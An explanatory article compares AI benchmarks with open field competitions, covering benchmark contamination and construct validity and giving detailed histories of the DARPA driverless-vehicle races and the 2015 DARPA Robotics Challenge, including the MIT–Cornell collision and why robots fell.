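# What open field competitions reveal about AI systems that benchmarks miss

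## What is an open field competition, and how does it differ from a benchmark?

An open field competition is a public event in which several teams' AI systems attempt the same task at a set time, outside their builders' laboratories and under conditions that the organisers choose. The best-known examples are the driverless-vehicle races that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held between 2004 and 2007. Other competitions have tested robots at playing football or clearing up after disasters, and computer programs at finding and repairing software flaws. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) traces regular robot contests back to 1991, when AAAI, a learned society for AI research, began its series. RoboCup, now best known for robot football, followed in 1997.

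Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks rather than open field competitions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and different laboratories can use them to compare systems.

### What a benchmark score measures

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, consists of grade-school mathematics problems in words. A model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the reference answer, and people read the total as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes this kind of score as a weighted average:

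Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and R(π, μ) is the system's result on that task. The sum is over all tasks in M. E is the expected value, used because a system's result on a task can vary between runs.

The formula describes only performance on M. A claim about "reasoning" also needs construct validity, a term from psychology for how well a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The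 examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

### Why scores can be too high

A benchmark score overstates a model's ability when the model's training data contains the test material or close copies of it, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers scrape benchmark files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the problems. Collections of questions and answers used for later training may contain benchmark-like items, and some developers include test items on purpose. Filters that remove exact copies can miss paraphrases.

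*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence of benchmark leakage from four base models, which are trained to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, produced other questions from the same tests, none of them in its input, together with the reference answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typing error in one of them. The researchers recalculated the models' averages over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four to last. This correction is harsh because the model could presumably have solved some leaked items unaided, but the search also missed anything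 short of an exact copy. Two of the other models lost less than two points, so not all models are heavily contaminated.

Developers can also train towards a test without seeing its questions, for instance by practising on very similar tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard to prevent because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to optimise for. One check is to change familiar tasks slightly and see whether scores fall. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks in their original form and 68.0% after changes to their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 75.8% to 62.5%. Scores may have fallen partly because the new versions are harder.

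Benchmark tasks are also tidy. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported fault in an open-source program and uses automated tests to check the repair. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four people who maintain such programs review 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The reviewers were strict, accepting only 68% of a set of human repairs that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. Some rejections were for style, but others were for failing to fix the fault or breaking other code. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would have revised the work, and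 the newest model dates from 2025.

### Why scores can be too low

Running a model costs money, so evaluators cap the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that it may use on a task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. A low cap hurts performance most on long tasks. AISI estimates that one of its simulated cyberattack exercises would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could complete it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

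*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large token budgets. A cap that was adequate for last year's models may therefore hide more of what this year's can do. However, the set-up was generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and in one version of the experiment it was told after each one whether it was right, which few real jobs allow. Extra tokens also did not help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, AISI saw every model's score level off within its usual budget.

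Incidental obstacles also lower scores. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions such as running commands or using websites, may be able to do a task but fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep automated visitors out. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a person can clear such an obstacle in a single closely watched run, but can hardly do so in hundreds of automated ones. Graders can also lower scores by mistake. OpenAI has warned that coding benchmarks borrow tests written to validate one specific change, and that these tests can be too strict with other solutions. It is less clear how often this matters. When METR checked a small sample of repairs that the automated grader had failed, it found valid ones in only 1 of 27 tasks.

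A single score can contain errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### What makes an event a field competition

DARPA's Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007 had almost all the typical features. DARPA put 11 driverless vehicles on the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California, along with thirty cars driven by professionals to create traffic. The teams received a map of the roads two days earlier but learned which checkpoints their vehicle had to visit only five minutes before it set off. Officials around the course noted unsafe driving, a crowd of thousands watched, and DARPA broadcast the day live over the internet. Stanford's car crossed the line first, a minute ahead of one from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University, but the Carnegie Mellon car won. Because the vehicles had set off one by one, the judges considered each car's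 own running time rather than the finishing order, together with how well it had followed California's driving rules.

Everyone competes in one place and at one time, under conditions the organisers set. The organisers judge the whole system, so good cameras cannot make up for bad steering. Teams get few attempts, and the public sees what happens. At DARPA's 2015 contest for disaster robots, each team had two tries and kept the better one, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015). Some events, such as robot football, add an opponent. Hernández-Orallo calls such contests "peer confrontation" and notes that their results are relative to the other participants. A win shows that a system beat that year's field, which may have been weak.

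Other tests share some of these features. A benchmark has common tasks and a common scoring rule, but developers can run it in private as often as they like. An online leaderboard publicly ranks systems on a shared test, and some leaderboards pit models against each other, but entrants usually choose when to submit and can resubmit an improved version. A private field test, such as a company's trial of a prototype car on real roads, exposes the whole system to realistic conditions, but the company chooses the road, the day and which results to release.

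An open field competition is most similar to a staged field trial, a planned test of a system in realistic conditions, with or without rivals, to learn how it behaves. The "open-world evaluations" that Kapoor and colleagues recommend are mostly staged field trials. Researchers give an agent a long, messy task, often on live websites and services, and read the record of what it did instead of relying on one overall score. These trials are useful for finding out what an agent can do at its best. They are less useful for ranking agents, because the same agent may vary more from run to run than two agents differ from each other.

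Any field result also depends on how much people helped, so a report that a robot "completed the course" can describe very different achievements. An intervention is any human help during a run, from a typed hint to picking up a fallen robot. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. In 2007 DARPA allowed no remote control except the organisers' emergency stop, but when the cars from Cornell and MIT bumped into each other, officials separated them and let them drive on. The 2015 robots worked with human operators over a badly degraded communications link. Anderson and colleagues found that most teams in RoboCup's rescue contests relied on at least some teleoperation.

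### The case for leaving the laboratory, and a warning

Roboticists worried about self-chosen tests well before language models existed. In *Robot Competitions* (2006), Behnke complained that researchers typically reported results for one robot, on tasks they had picked themselves, in the laboratory where they had built it. Nobody could compare these results across laboratories. The evidence was often a video, but such "proof by video" doesn't show that a robot works every time, or in slightly less controlled conditions. Hernández-Orallo makes a related point about AI research in general. When a team chooses the problems for testing its own method, what looks like average performance may be the best case.

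A competition takes those choices away from the builders. They must bring their robot to an unfamiliar place on a date someone else has set, and everyone can compare it directly with its rivals. But because a competition tests entire robots, a defeat often leaves it unclear whether perception, the control software or a motor was at fault. Behnke therefore recommended that organisers add tests of single subsystems and require teams to publish technical descriptions. Behnke was not a neutral observer, having written the rules for RoboCup's humanoid league that year. Behnke also took a third title in a row for a team from Osaka as proof that the football results were an objective measure despite luck. That evidence is weak, but the main argument does not depend on it.

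Anderson and colleagues, who helped to run a rival contest for humanoid robots, agreed that testing in public is valuable. Researchers can leave a failed experiment out of a paper, but a crowd sees the robot fail. However, they worried about the crowd's influence on the contest. Robots in one RoboCup league carried devices that shot the ball at great speed, or held it close while the robot turned. Neither device had a counterpart in human football, and both were easier to develop than good AI, so they were examples of the narrow engineering that contests can encourage. Anderson and colleagues expected the devices to stay, partly because teams had invested in them and partly because fast games are exciting to watch. They also thought that Sony's robot dogs had stayed in the contest for years after production ended in part because the public found them cute. Organisers cannot simply ignore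 what spectators like, since spectators help to pay for an expensive event, but the features that draw them may add little to science.

### DARPA's competitions

DARPA, an agency of the US Defense Department, has run many of the largest events. Its *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) cites the law that lets the department award prizes of up to $10 million through the agency for research with military uses. According to the report, DARPA held the first race to speed up progress on driverless vehicles and to get more people working on them, including people who would not normally work on a defence problem. Measuring the state of the art was not among the stated goals. The agency accordingly called the race a success, though no vehicle finished.

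| Year | Event and task | Entrants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Grand Challenge: cross 142 miles of desert without a driver | 106 applied, 15 qualified | No vehicle finished; the best got stuck at mile 7.4 |
| 2005 | Second Grand Challenge: 132 miles of desert | 195 entered, 23 started | Five finished |
| 2007 | Urban Challenge: drive in traffic and obey the rules of the road | 89 applied, 11 reached the final | Six finished |
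| 2015 | Robotics Challenge finals: eight disaster-response tasks in an hour | 23 teams | Three completed all eight tasks |
| 2016 | Cyber Grand Challenge: find, exploit and patch software flaws | Seven automated systems | Mayhem won despite a system failure |
| 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge final: find and patch flaws planted in real software | Seven teams | Teams found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43 |

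Even the organisers' figures need some care. DARPA (2014) wrote ten years later that 15 vehicles left the gate in 2004, but its report from the time shows that two of the 15 withdrew before the start. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which raised the share that the teams found from 77% to 86%. For 2015, Scientific American reports that the three complete runs took between just under 45 and just over 55 minutes. The 2016 entry is based on a news report, *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*, which describes a winner that scored zero in several of the later rounds.

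### What a field event might add

Events like these might add four things to a benchmark score. First, they test whether the parts of a system work together. DARPA recorded that in 2004 one vehicle's brakes locked in the start area and another flipped over at its first right-angle turn. A test of route-planning software alone would have caught neither problem. Second, they test systems in unfamiliar conditions, since builders cannot rehearse a route that they receive five minutes before the start. Third, in some events, rivals can look for a system's weaknesses and adapt to them. Fourth, they provide public accountability. DARPA's report on the 2004 race lists where each of the 15 vehicles ended up and, in most cases, why.

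None of these is unique to competitions. Benchmark designers can keep tasks secret until the day of the test, and developers can pay people to attack their systems. The case for competitions therefore depends on whether they have exposed faults that cheaper tests missed.

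## What did the driverless races of 2004 to 2007 expose?

Most of the faults in the 2004 race were simple, and a few more weeks of practice in any desert would probably have revealed them. DARPA had offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove fastest from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, within ten hours, and thirteen vehicles attempted the route. Besides the one with locked brakes and the one that overturned, DARPA recorded two that hit walls at the start, one that circled the wrong way, one that got tangled in wire, and one that sat off the route for 90 minutes while its sensors failed to find the way back. Eight vehicles had completed a 1.4-mile qualifying course earlier that week, but only four got as far as 1.4 miles in the race.

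Those four met harder problems. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, a converted Humvee, went the farthest, 7.4 miles (about 12 km). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*, it misjudged a hairpin bend by six inches and got stuck on the edge of the road. The next vehicle got stuck on an embankment and the third against a rock the size of a football. The fourth stopped on a steep hill, in gear and with its engine running, because it did not apply enough throttle. Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) quotes a DARPA manager saying the course became considerably more difficult after the first five miles. Nobody learned how any of the vehicles would have handled the other 134 miles, or ten hours of continuous driving.

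Sandstorm also had a lot of human help before it set off. Scientific American describes 14 "route editors" who went over every metre of the course on satellite images and maps, choosing its speeds and directions. The rules banned help during the run but allowed this kind of preparation.

### What Stanford built for the second race

DARPA doubled the prize for the second race, which began and ended in Primm on 8 October 2005, and chose the starters more carefully. According to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006), officials watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams and tested 43 vehicles at a speedway before picking 23. Four of the five finishers kept within the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a huge truck called TerraMax, averaged 10.2 mph and took nearly 13 hours.

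At least 21 of the 23 vehicles in the 2005 race went further than Sandstorm had in 2004. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the 2005 course began on a flat, dry lake bed, whereas the 2004 course had reached steep hairpins by mile 7. However, the 2005 course ended with Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side, which all five finishers got down.

The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg that a Stanford team had fitted with five laser scanners, a camera and six computers. It finished in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues explain in *Stanley* (2006) that DARPA had told competitors an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could manage the course, so the team treated the race as a software problem.

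False obstacles were one of the main difficulties. Lasers measured the height of the ground ahead, and the software looked for points close together whose heights differed by more than a set amount, such as 15 cm. But the car pitched and rolled as it drove, and an error of less than half a degree in its estimate of its own tilt could make flat ground look like a wall. In the team's test data, this method marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked.

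The team noticed that the errors grew with the time between two measurements. It replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic one, which marks an obstacle only if

p(|z₁ − z₂| > δ) > α

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two measured heights, δ is the height that counts as an obstacle, and α is a confidence threshold. The software models the variance of the height difference as growing in proportion to the time between the measurements, so it treats a difference between an old measurement and a new one as less certain. To set the values, the team had a person drive over clear ground and labelled everything under the wheels as drivable. The share of drivable ground that the software marked as blocked fell to 0.002%.

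Stanley's lasers had a range of only about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 mph, but the team thought it needed 35 mph. So the software used camera images to learn the colour of the ground that the lasers had just shown to be safe, and looked for more of it further away. If it found no clear path within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 mph. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, almost exactly Sandstorm's time that day.

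The team also tested far more than most 2004 entrants could have. The average distance between failures that forced a human driver to take over rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005. The team's car drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event, including a single run of 200 miles, without any such failure.

Even so, the race produced a fault the team had not expected. Stanley's stream of laser data froze 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds, mostly between miles 22 and 35. The software then put the wrong times on the measurements, and phantom obstacles appeared on its map. Stanley swerved significantly four times because of this and once drove up on the bank beside the road. The test log might not have shown such swerves, since it included only failures that needed a human to intervene.

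The second race also tested abilities that no vehicle had needed in 2004, when none got far enough. In Beer Bottle Pass, the GPS corridor that DARPA supplied lined up badly with the road, so Stanley had to detect the road with its own sensors. It drove an average of 66 cm to the right of the corridor's centre, and Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving along the centre would have been fatal in many places.

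Qualifying runs exposed some weaknesses before the desert race. Princeton's vehicle did well in three of its five runs, but Princeton PAVE's *2005 Grand Challenge* reports "serious software reliability issues" in the other two. The vehicle still reached the final, where it covered 10 miles. DARPA found that qualifying results closely matched race results, which is a point in favour of the shorter and cheaper test.

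### An engine fault that decided the race

Stanley might not have won in 2005 if the engine of H1ghlander, one of Carnegie Mellon's two Humvees, had worked properly. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that the team leader, William "Red" Whittaker, set target times of 6.3 hours for H1ghlander, the newer Humvee, and a cautious 7.0 hours for Sandstorm. Sandstorm finished second in 7 hours and 5 minutes, and H1ghlander finished third in 7 hours and 14 minutes.

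H1ghlander started first and pulled away from Stanley, but about two hours into the race its engine began to falter. The car could not reach the speeds its software commanded, even on level ground, and it apparently rolled backwards on some climbs. The team estimated that it lost more than 40 minutes. Without that delay, H1ghlander would have finished in roughly 6 hours and 34 minutes, about 20 minutes ahead of Stanley.

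The team examined the fuel, oil, transmission fluid and electrical system, and found nothing. Ackerman reports in *Carnegie Mellon Solves 12-Year-Old DARPA Grand Challenge Mystery* that the explanation came twelve years later, in 2017, when the team was cleaning H1ghlander for an anniversary display with the engine running. A team member leaned a knee on a small filter between the engine's control unit and its fuel injectors, and the engine began to die. Touching the filter lightly made the engine lose power, and pushing on it stopped the engine completely.

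This is good evidence that the filter was to blame, though nobody can show that it was already faulty on race day. Thrun, who led the Stanford team, accepted that luck played a part and called the win "a complete act of randomness". That overstates the role of luck, since Stanley still had to drive 132 miles by itself. But the finishing order of the top three cars is weak evidence about whose software was best.

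The AI may also have been partly at fault. Several team members suspected that the filter was damaged on 19 September, less than three weeks before the race. H1ghlander had just completed a 140-mile test and was driving itself back when it left the track, climbed a slope and rolled over. If that accident damaged the filter, a failure of autonomous driving may have led to the engine trouble that lost Carnegie Mellon the race. No one could have learned this from the finishing times, which is the difficulty Behnke described with tests of whole systems.

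### How two cars failed together

The cars barely interacted in either desert race. When a faster car caught up with a slower one in 2005, officials stopped the slower car so the faster one could drive around it. Thrun and colleagues wrote that Stanley could not drive in traffic.

The Urban Challenge of 2007 removed this protection. Each car had to drive about 60 miles in three missions, with the other robots and human drivers on the same streets. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, list seven collisions or close calls between robots in about six hours. The best documented is the low-speed collision between MIT's Land Rover, Talos, and Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe, Skynet. The two teams compared their logs and wrote the analysis together, so there is an account from inside both cars:

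1. Skynet reached a junction first and began to turn. Its software had drawn the lane with straight lines between DARPA's GPS points, which cut off part of the bend, and concrete barriers took up much of the rest. Small errors in measurement were enough to make the way look blocked, so the car kept braking.
2. A phantom obstacle appeared on Skynet's map for about two seconds. The software concluded that the lane was blocked and backed the car up towards the stop line.
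3. Talos was behind the official car that followed Skynet. A bug in MIT's mapping software had made the lane three metres too wide on the left, so Talos drove past the official car instead of queuing. It stopped while Skynet was in the way, then moved up to the stop line.
4. Talos found no traffic coming from the left and pulled out around Skynet. MIT's software reported an object as moving only if it went faster than 3 metres per second. It therefore handled Skynet as a fixed obstacle and made no prediction of where it would go.
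5. Skynet's software was by now in its last stage of recovery and waiting for the path to clear. Just as Talos came alongside, a small change in the sensor data made the path look open. Skynet moved forward at about 1.5 metres per second. Its software disregarded Talos, which was outside the lane as Skynet had drawn it and not yet in front.
6. Talos steered right to line up with its new lane. About half a second before the impact, its software found that no safe path remained. The emergency plan was to brake hard while keeping to the last steering path, which now led into Skynet.

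Both cars had only minor scrapes and went on to finish. Fletcher and colleagues point out that Talos would have got past if Skynet had stayed still. Talos would have given way if Skynet had moved faster than 3 metres per second. Skynet's stopping and reversing had also done little harm on its own. The software went into this recovery mode ten times that day, and only one instance led to a collision.

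The choices behind the crash were reasonable. Cornell's software used probabilities to decide which sensor readings belonged to which object, and wrong assignments produced phantoms. MIT set its speed threshold high because a stationary wall can seem to move as a car drives past it. Until June 2007, MIT had tried to identify vehicles explicitly. Then, in a test, the software briefly lost track of a waiting car, treated it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and sent Talos out of turn. The team fixed this by no longer classifying objects as vehicles, which also removed a way to recognise that a stationary car might be about to move.

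Private tests were unlikely to reproduce this chain of events, because each team had only its own robot and human drivers to test it against. People make allowances for a strange car in ways that another robot did not. Earlier in the race, an official drove up on the kerb to keep clear of Skynet, although there was room to pass on the road. DARPA's traffic drivers could not make eye contact with the robots, so they watched the robots' front wheels to judge where they would go next.

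But the teams could have found some of the causes of the collision on their own. Fletcher and colleagues attribute the lane-width bug to gaps in testing, and without it Talos would have stayed in the queue. About 90 minutes before its collision with Skynet, Talos had also collided with another slow-moving robot, Caroline, which it had likewise treated as a fixed object. A person driving slowly towards Talos on a test track might have exposed the same weakness. The event added rivals that behaved in ways nobody on the MIT team would have thought to script.

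One of the competition's qualifying tests may have contributed to the crash. It required cars to merge briskly into a lane to escape heavy oncoming traffic, and both teams had tuned their cars to get into lane quickly. But the cars collided on a one-way road, where there was no oncoming traffic.

### From the race to the road

The Urban Challenge was still much easier than driving in a city. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights and was closed to the public, and the weather was fine. An official followed each robot and could stop it by radio. Officials did so in five of the seven incidents that Fletcher and colleagues list. In one of them they prevented a collision, but they had also helped cause the incident by stopping one car in a lane that another was about to enter.

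The record was also far from good enough for public roads. If all 11 cars had driven their full 60 miles, seven incidents would mean one every 94 miles, but five cars did not finish, so the true rate was higher. The list covers only encounters between robots, and it may be more complete for Talos and Skynet because the researchers had their logs.

Some hopes from the time now look far too optimistic. In 2000, Congress set a goal that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA cited it as a reason for holding the races. The army came nowhere near it. After the 2007 race, Fletcher and colleagues hoped that cars would broadcast their intentions to one another, and thought this was achievable. They also expected digital maps to carry much more detail about lanes and oncoming traffic. Detailed maps became a standard tool for driverless cars, but communication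 between cars did not become common, and robotaxis have had to predict other drivers' movements from sensor data.

Google began its driverless-car project in 2009 with engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. The project became Waymo, a company that first opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge. In 2026, robotaxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, among pedestrians and through traffic lights. Their operators still choose the areas they serve and keep staff whom a car can contact when it gets stuck.

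## Why did robots that worked in the laboratory fail at the DARPA Robotics Challenge?

DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, eight years after the Urban Challenge. Robots had to drive, walk, climb and use tools in a mock disaster, for a first prize of $2 million. The scenario was based on the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where radiation kept workers away from doors, valves and switches made for human hands. Several leading teams had practised on copies of the course, but only three of the 23 teams completed it, and most of the humanoid robots fell over.

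Most failures had small causes, such as a missed step in a procedure or an overheated motor. Each robot had to get through eight tasks in a row, so a small fault could spoil a run at many points.

### Eight tasks in an hour

Each robot had to drive a utility vehicle, get out of it, open a door and go through, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a "surprise" task, cross either cinder blocks or light debris, and climb four stairs. Each task was worth one point. Teams had an hour to finish the course and made one run on each of the two days, and only the better run counted. The robots had no safety ropes. If one fell or got stuck, people could put it back on its feet, but the team lost ten minutes.

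The operators sat in a garage on the other side of the fairgrounds and could not watch the course. Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015) reports that DARPA restricted their connection to the robot once it went through the door. A link of 9,600 bits per second stayed open, enough to report the robot's joint positions but not to send live video. Camera images and 3D scans came in one-second bursts, and operators sometimes waited 30 seconds for the next one. DARPA wanted to force teams to give their robots more autonomy, as a real disaster might.

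KAIST, a South Korean university, won with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. IHMC, a research institute in Florida, came second with Atlas, a two-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics. Six other teams also used an Atlas. Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue team came third with CHIMP, an ape-like machine with tracks on its limbs. NimbRo, which came fourth, was much faster than the top three, finishing seven tasks in 34 minutes according to Scientific American, but it missed the eighth.

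### What the teams reported

The fullest post-mortem is *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who had competed as WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon. They asked the teams to explain their mishaps and reviewed videos of the runs. Reporting was voluntary, so some mistakes may have gone unreported, but the admitted mistakes are credible because teams had little reason to invent them.

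Operators caused much of the trouble. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, or a reset or other long delay. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) describes one of its errors in *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017). On the first day, its Atlas robot had to step down from a flat cinder block onto a tilted one. The robot's ankles did not bend far enough for a long downward step, so the operators normally made it lean forward and stand taller first. This time they did not realise that the step needed this adjustment. The ankle reached its limit and the robot fell backwards.

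Small differences between practice and the competition also caused problems. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO fell as it came off the cinder blocks because its estimate of the ground height was off by 4 cm. WPI-CMU had to change settings that had long worked reliably at home, perhaps because its robot was running on a battery for the first time. A person would hardly notice most of these differences, and a damaged building would contain far larger ones.

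IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance, even though they had tested their software in simulation and on real robots in copies of the course. IHMC had tried particularly hard to follow good software practice, yet a bug in its stair-climbing code contributed to a second fall on the first day. Atkeson and colleagues think more time on the real robot would have helped their own team, but doubt that more simulation would have made much difference. A simulator includes only the problems its programmers have thought of, and may leave out problems that real robots have, such as leaking oil, sticky joints and feet that slip.

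Heat was another problem. The motors in the Atlas robots' forearms overheated and shut down automatically, and the motors in NimbRo's robot also overheated. KAIST and Schaft, the team that won the 2013 trials, had both put a lot of work into cooling.

Other hardware broke. WPI-CMU's Atlas typically ran for hours, or at most days, before a part failed, and the team could not repair it without Boston Dynamics. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team still planned to pick up and turn the drill with two hands, because that method was more reliable when both arms worked. Atkeson and colleagues later called the decision a big mistake and admitted to "wishful thinking" about the repairs. MIT had also chosen a two-handed method, and had to skip the drill on the first day after a fall broke one of its robot's forearms.

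The organisers caused some of the failures. On the second day, WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in a part of the course where DARPA had promised a good connection, and the clock kept running. CHIMP apparently lost its connection while driving, and crashed the car. But Atkeson and colleagues point out that both teams could have programmed their robots to carry on, or at least to stop the car, when the connection failed.

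Surprisingly, no robot held the stair rail, leaned on a wall or gripped the door frame to steady itself, although some braced themselves against the car while getting out. Extra contact makes balancing physically easier, but it makes movements harder to plan and control because the forces change each time a hand or foot touches something. IHMC also had faulty force sensors in its robot's wrists, so it could not trust the arms to hold a rail gently.

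### Did the robots fall because they moved too fast?

The two Carnegie Mellon teams disagreed about why the robots failed. CHIMP's designers meant it to be too stable to fall, but it fell on the first day, while WPI-CMU's two-legged Atlas stayed upright throughout. CHIMP's operators were trying for a fast time, and some people argued that it would have stayed up if they had gone more slowly.

Atkeson and colleagues found that operators made mistakes under pressure to finish tasks quickly, but found no evidence that any robot fell because of its own speed. In their view, none moved fast enough to lose control that way. The details of CHIMP's fall fit this explanation. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* reports that the robot had opened the door and still had its arms stretched out in front when the slope of the floor changed by two or three degrees. Its weight was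 so far forward that it tipped over. It then struggled back onto all fours without help, which no other robot managed after a fall.

IHMC's team said rushing also contributed to its robot's second fall, on the stairs. The team was short of time after the first fall and the penalty. The next day it deliberately went slower and completed the course.

### Why 95% was not good enough

A team could be good at every task and still have poor odds of completing the course. Suppose that a robot succeeds at each task with probability p, and that the tasks are independent, so success at one makes success at the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of a clean run, with no failed tasks, is

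P(clean run) = p⁸

If a robot has a 95% chance of completing each of eight tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of a clean run is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Its chance of two clean runs is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. For a 90% chance of one clean run, it needs a success rate of 0.9^(1/8), or about 98.7%, on each task.

| Success rate on each task | Chance that one run is clean | Chance that two runs are both clean | Chance that at least one of two is clean |
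|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 3% | 31% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 68% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 89% |
| 98.7% | 90% | 81% | 99% |

A 95% success rate is hard to distinguish from a 98.7% one in a laboratory. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting through 20 practice attempts without a failure, so its team could easily believe they had solved the task.

IHMC reported succeeding in more than four out of five attempts at every task, in its laboratory and while practicing at the event. Because a clean run requires success at every task, a rate of exactly four in five would produce one only about one time in six. IHMC had one clean run in two, which is about what a team with a success rate somewhat above 80% might expect, though two runs are far too few to estimate the rate.

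The tasks were not independent. IHMC's fall on the cinder blocks shifted parts of the robot's chest and upset its calibration, which the team thinks contributed to the fall on the stairs. Damage from a fall doesn't change the chance of a clean run, because the fall has already ruled one out, but it can make a team lose more points later that day and can also spoil the second run. MIT did worse on the second day because of damage from the first. However, teams could also fix problems overnight, and IHMC used the time to remove the bug in its stair-climbing code.

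Success rates also differed between tasks, and the lowest one limits the chance of a clean run. A robot that can use the drill only half the time has at most a 50% chance of completing every task. WPI-CMU was in roughly this position. Its method for getting out of the car worked all four times the team used it at the event, including rehearsals, but its robot failed the drill task on both days.

### The robot that did not fall

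On both days, WPI-CMU completed every task except the drill, scoring 14 of a possible 16 points in total. The team's paper, *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that WPI-CMU was the only team to try all the tasks and score points without a fall or physical help from people. A program design error caused one of the drill failures, and a break in the robot's forearm caused the other.

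The team chose to have its robot take a step about every four seconds, although it could walk reliably with a step every 0.8 seconds. The slower pace gave the operators time to stop it if something looked wrong. On the first day they saw that the robot had taken a bad step on the cinder blocks, and a camera on its knee showed one foot resting across two blocks. They stopped the robot, worked out a way to recover and continued.

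The robot also had an automatic error detector. Roboticists use a quantity called the capture point, which is roughly the place where a moving robot would have to put its foot in order to come to a stop. WPI-CMU added a correction for outside forces, such as a wall pushing back against the robot's arm:

corrected capture point = c + v√(z/g) + Δ

Here c is the point on the ground directly below the robot's centre of mass, v is the horizontal velocity of the centre of mass, z is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The term Δ represents the outside force as a distance on the ground. The software estimated Δ by comparing the robot's actual movement with the movement that a simple model predicted, so Δ also included the effect of errors in the team's estimate of the centre of mass.

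While the robot used its arms, the software checked whether the corrected capture point stayed within a safe area between and beneath its feet. If the point left this area, the software cancelled the arm movement and froze the robot's pose, but kept its balance control running. A human operator then took over. Simpler warnings worked less well. Those based on the position of the centre of mass usually came too late because they didn't account for how fast the robot was moving, and those based on pressure under the feet produced too many false alarms.

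The detector prevented a fall on the second day. When the robot began to cut the wall, its right forearm broke, jammed the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operator moved it back into balance. The team lost the point for the drill but could go on to the next task. A related check had stopped the robot during the rehearsal, when its head caught on the door frame.

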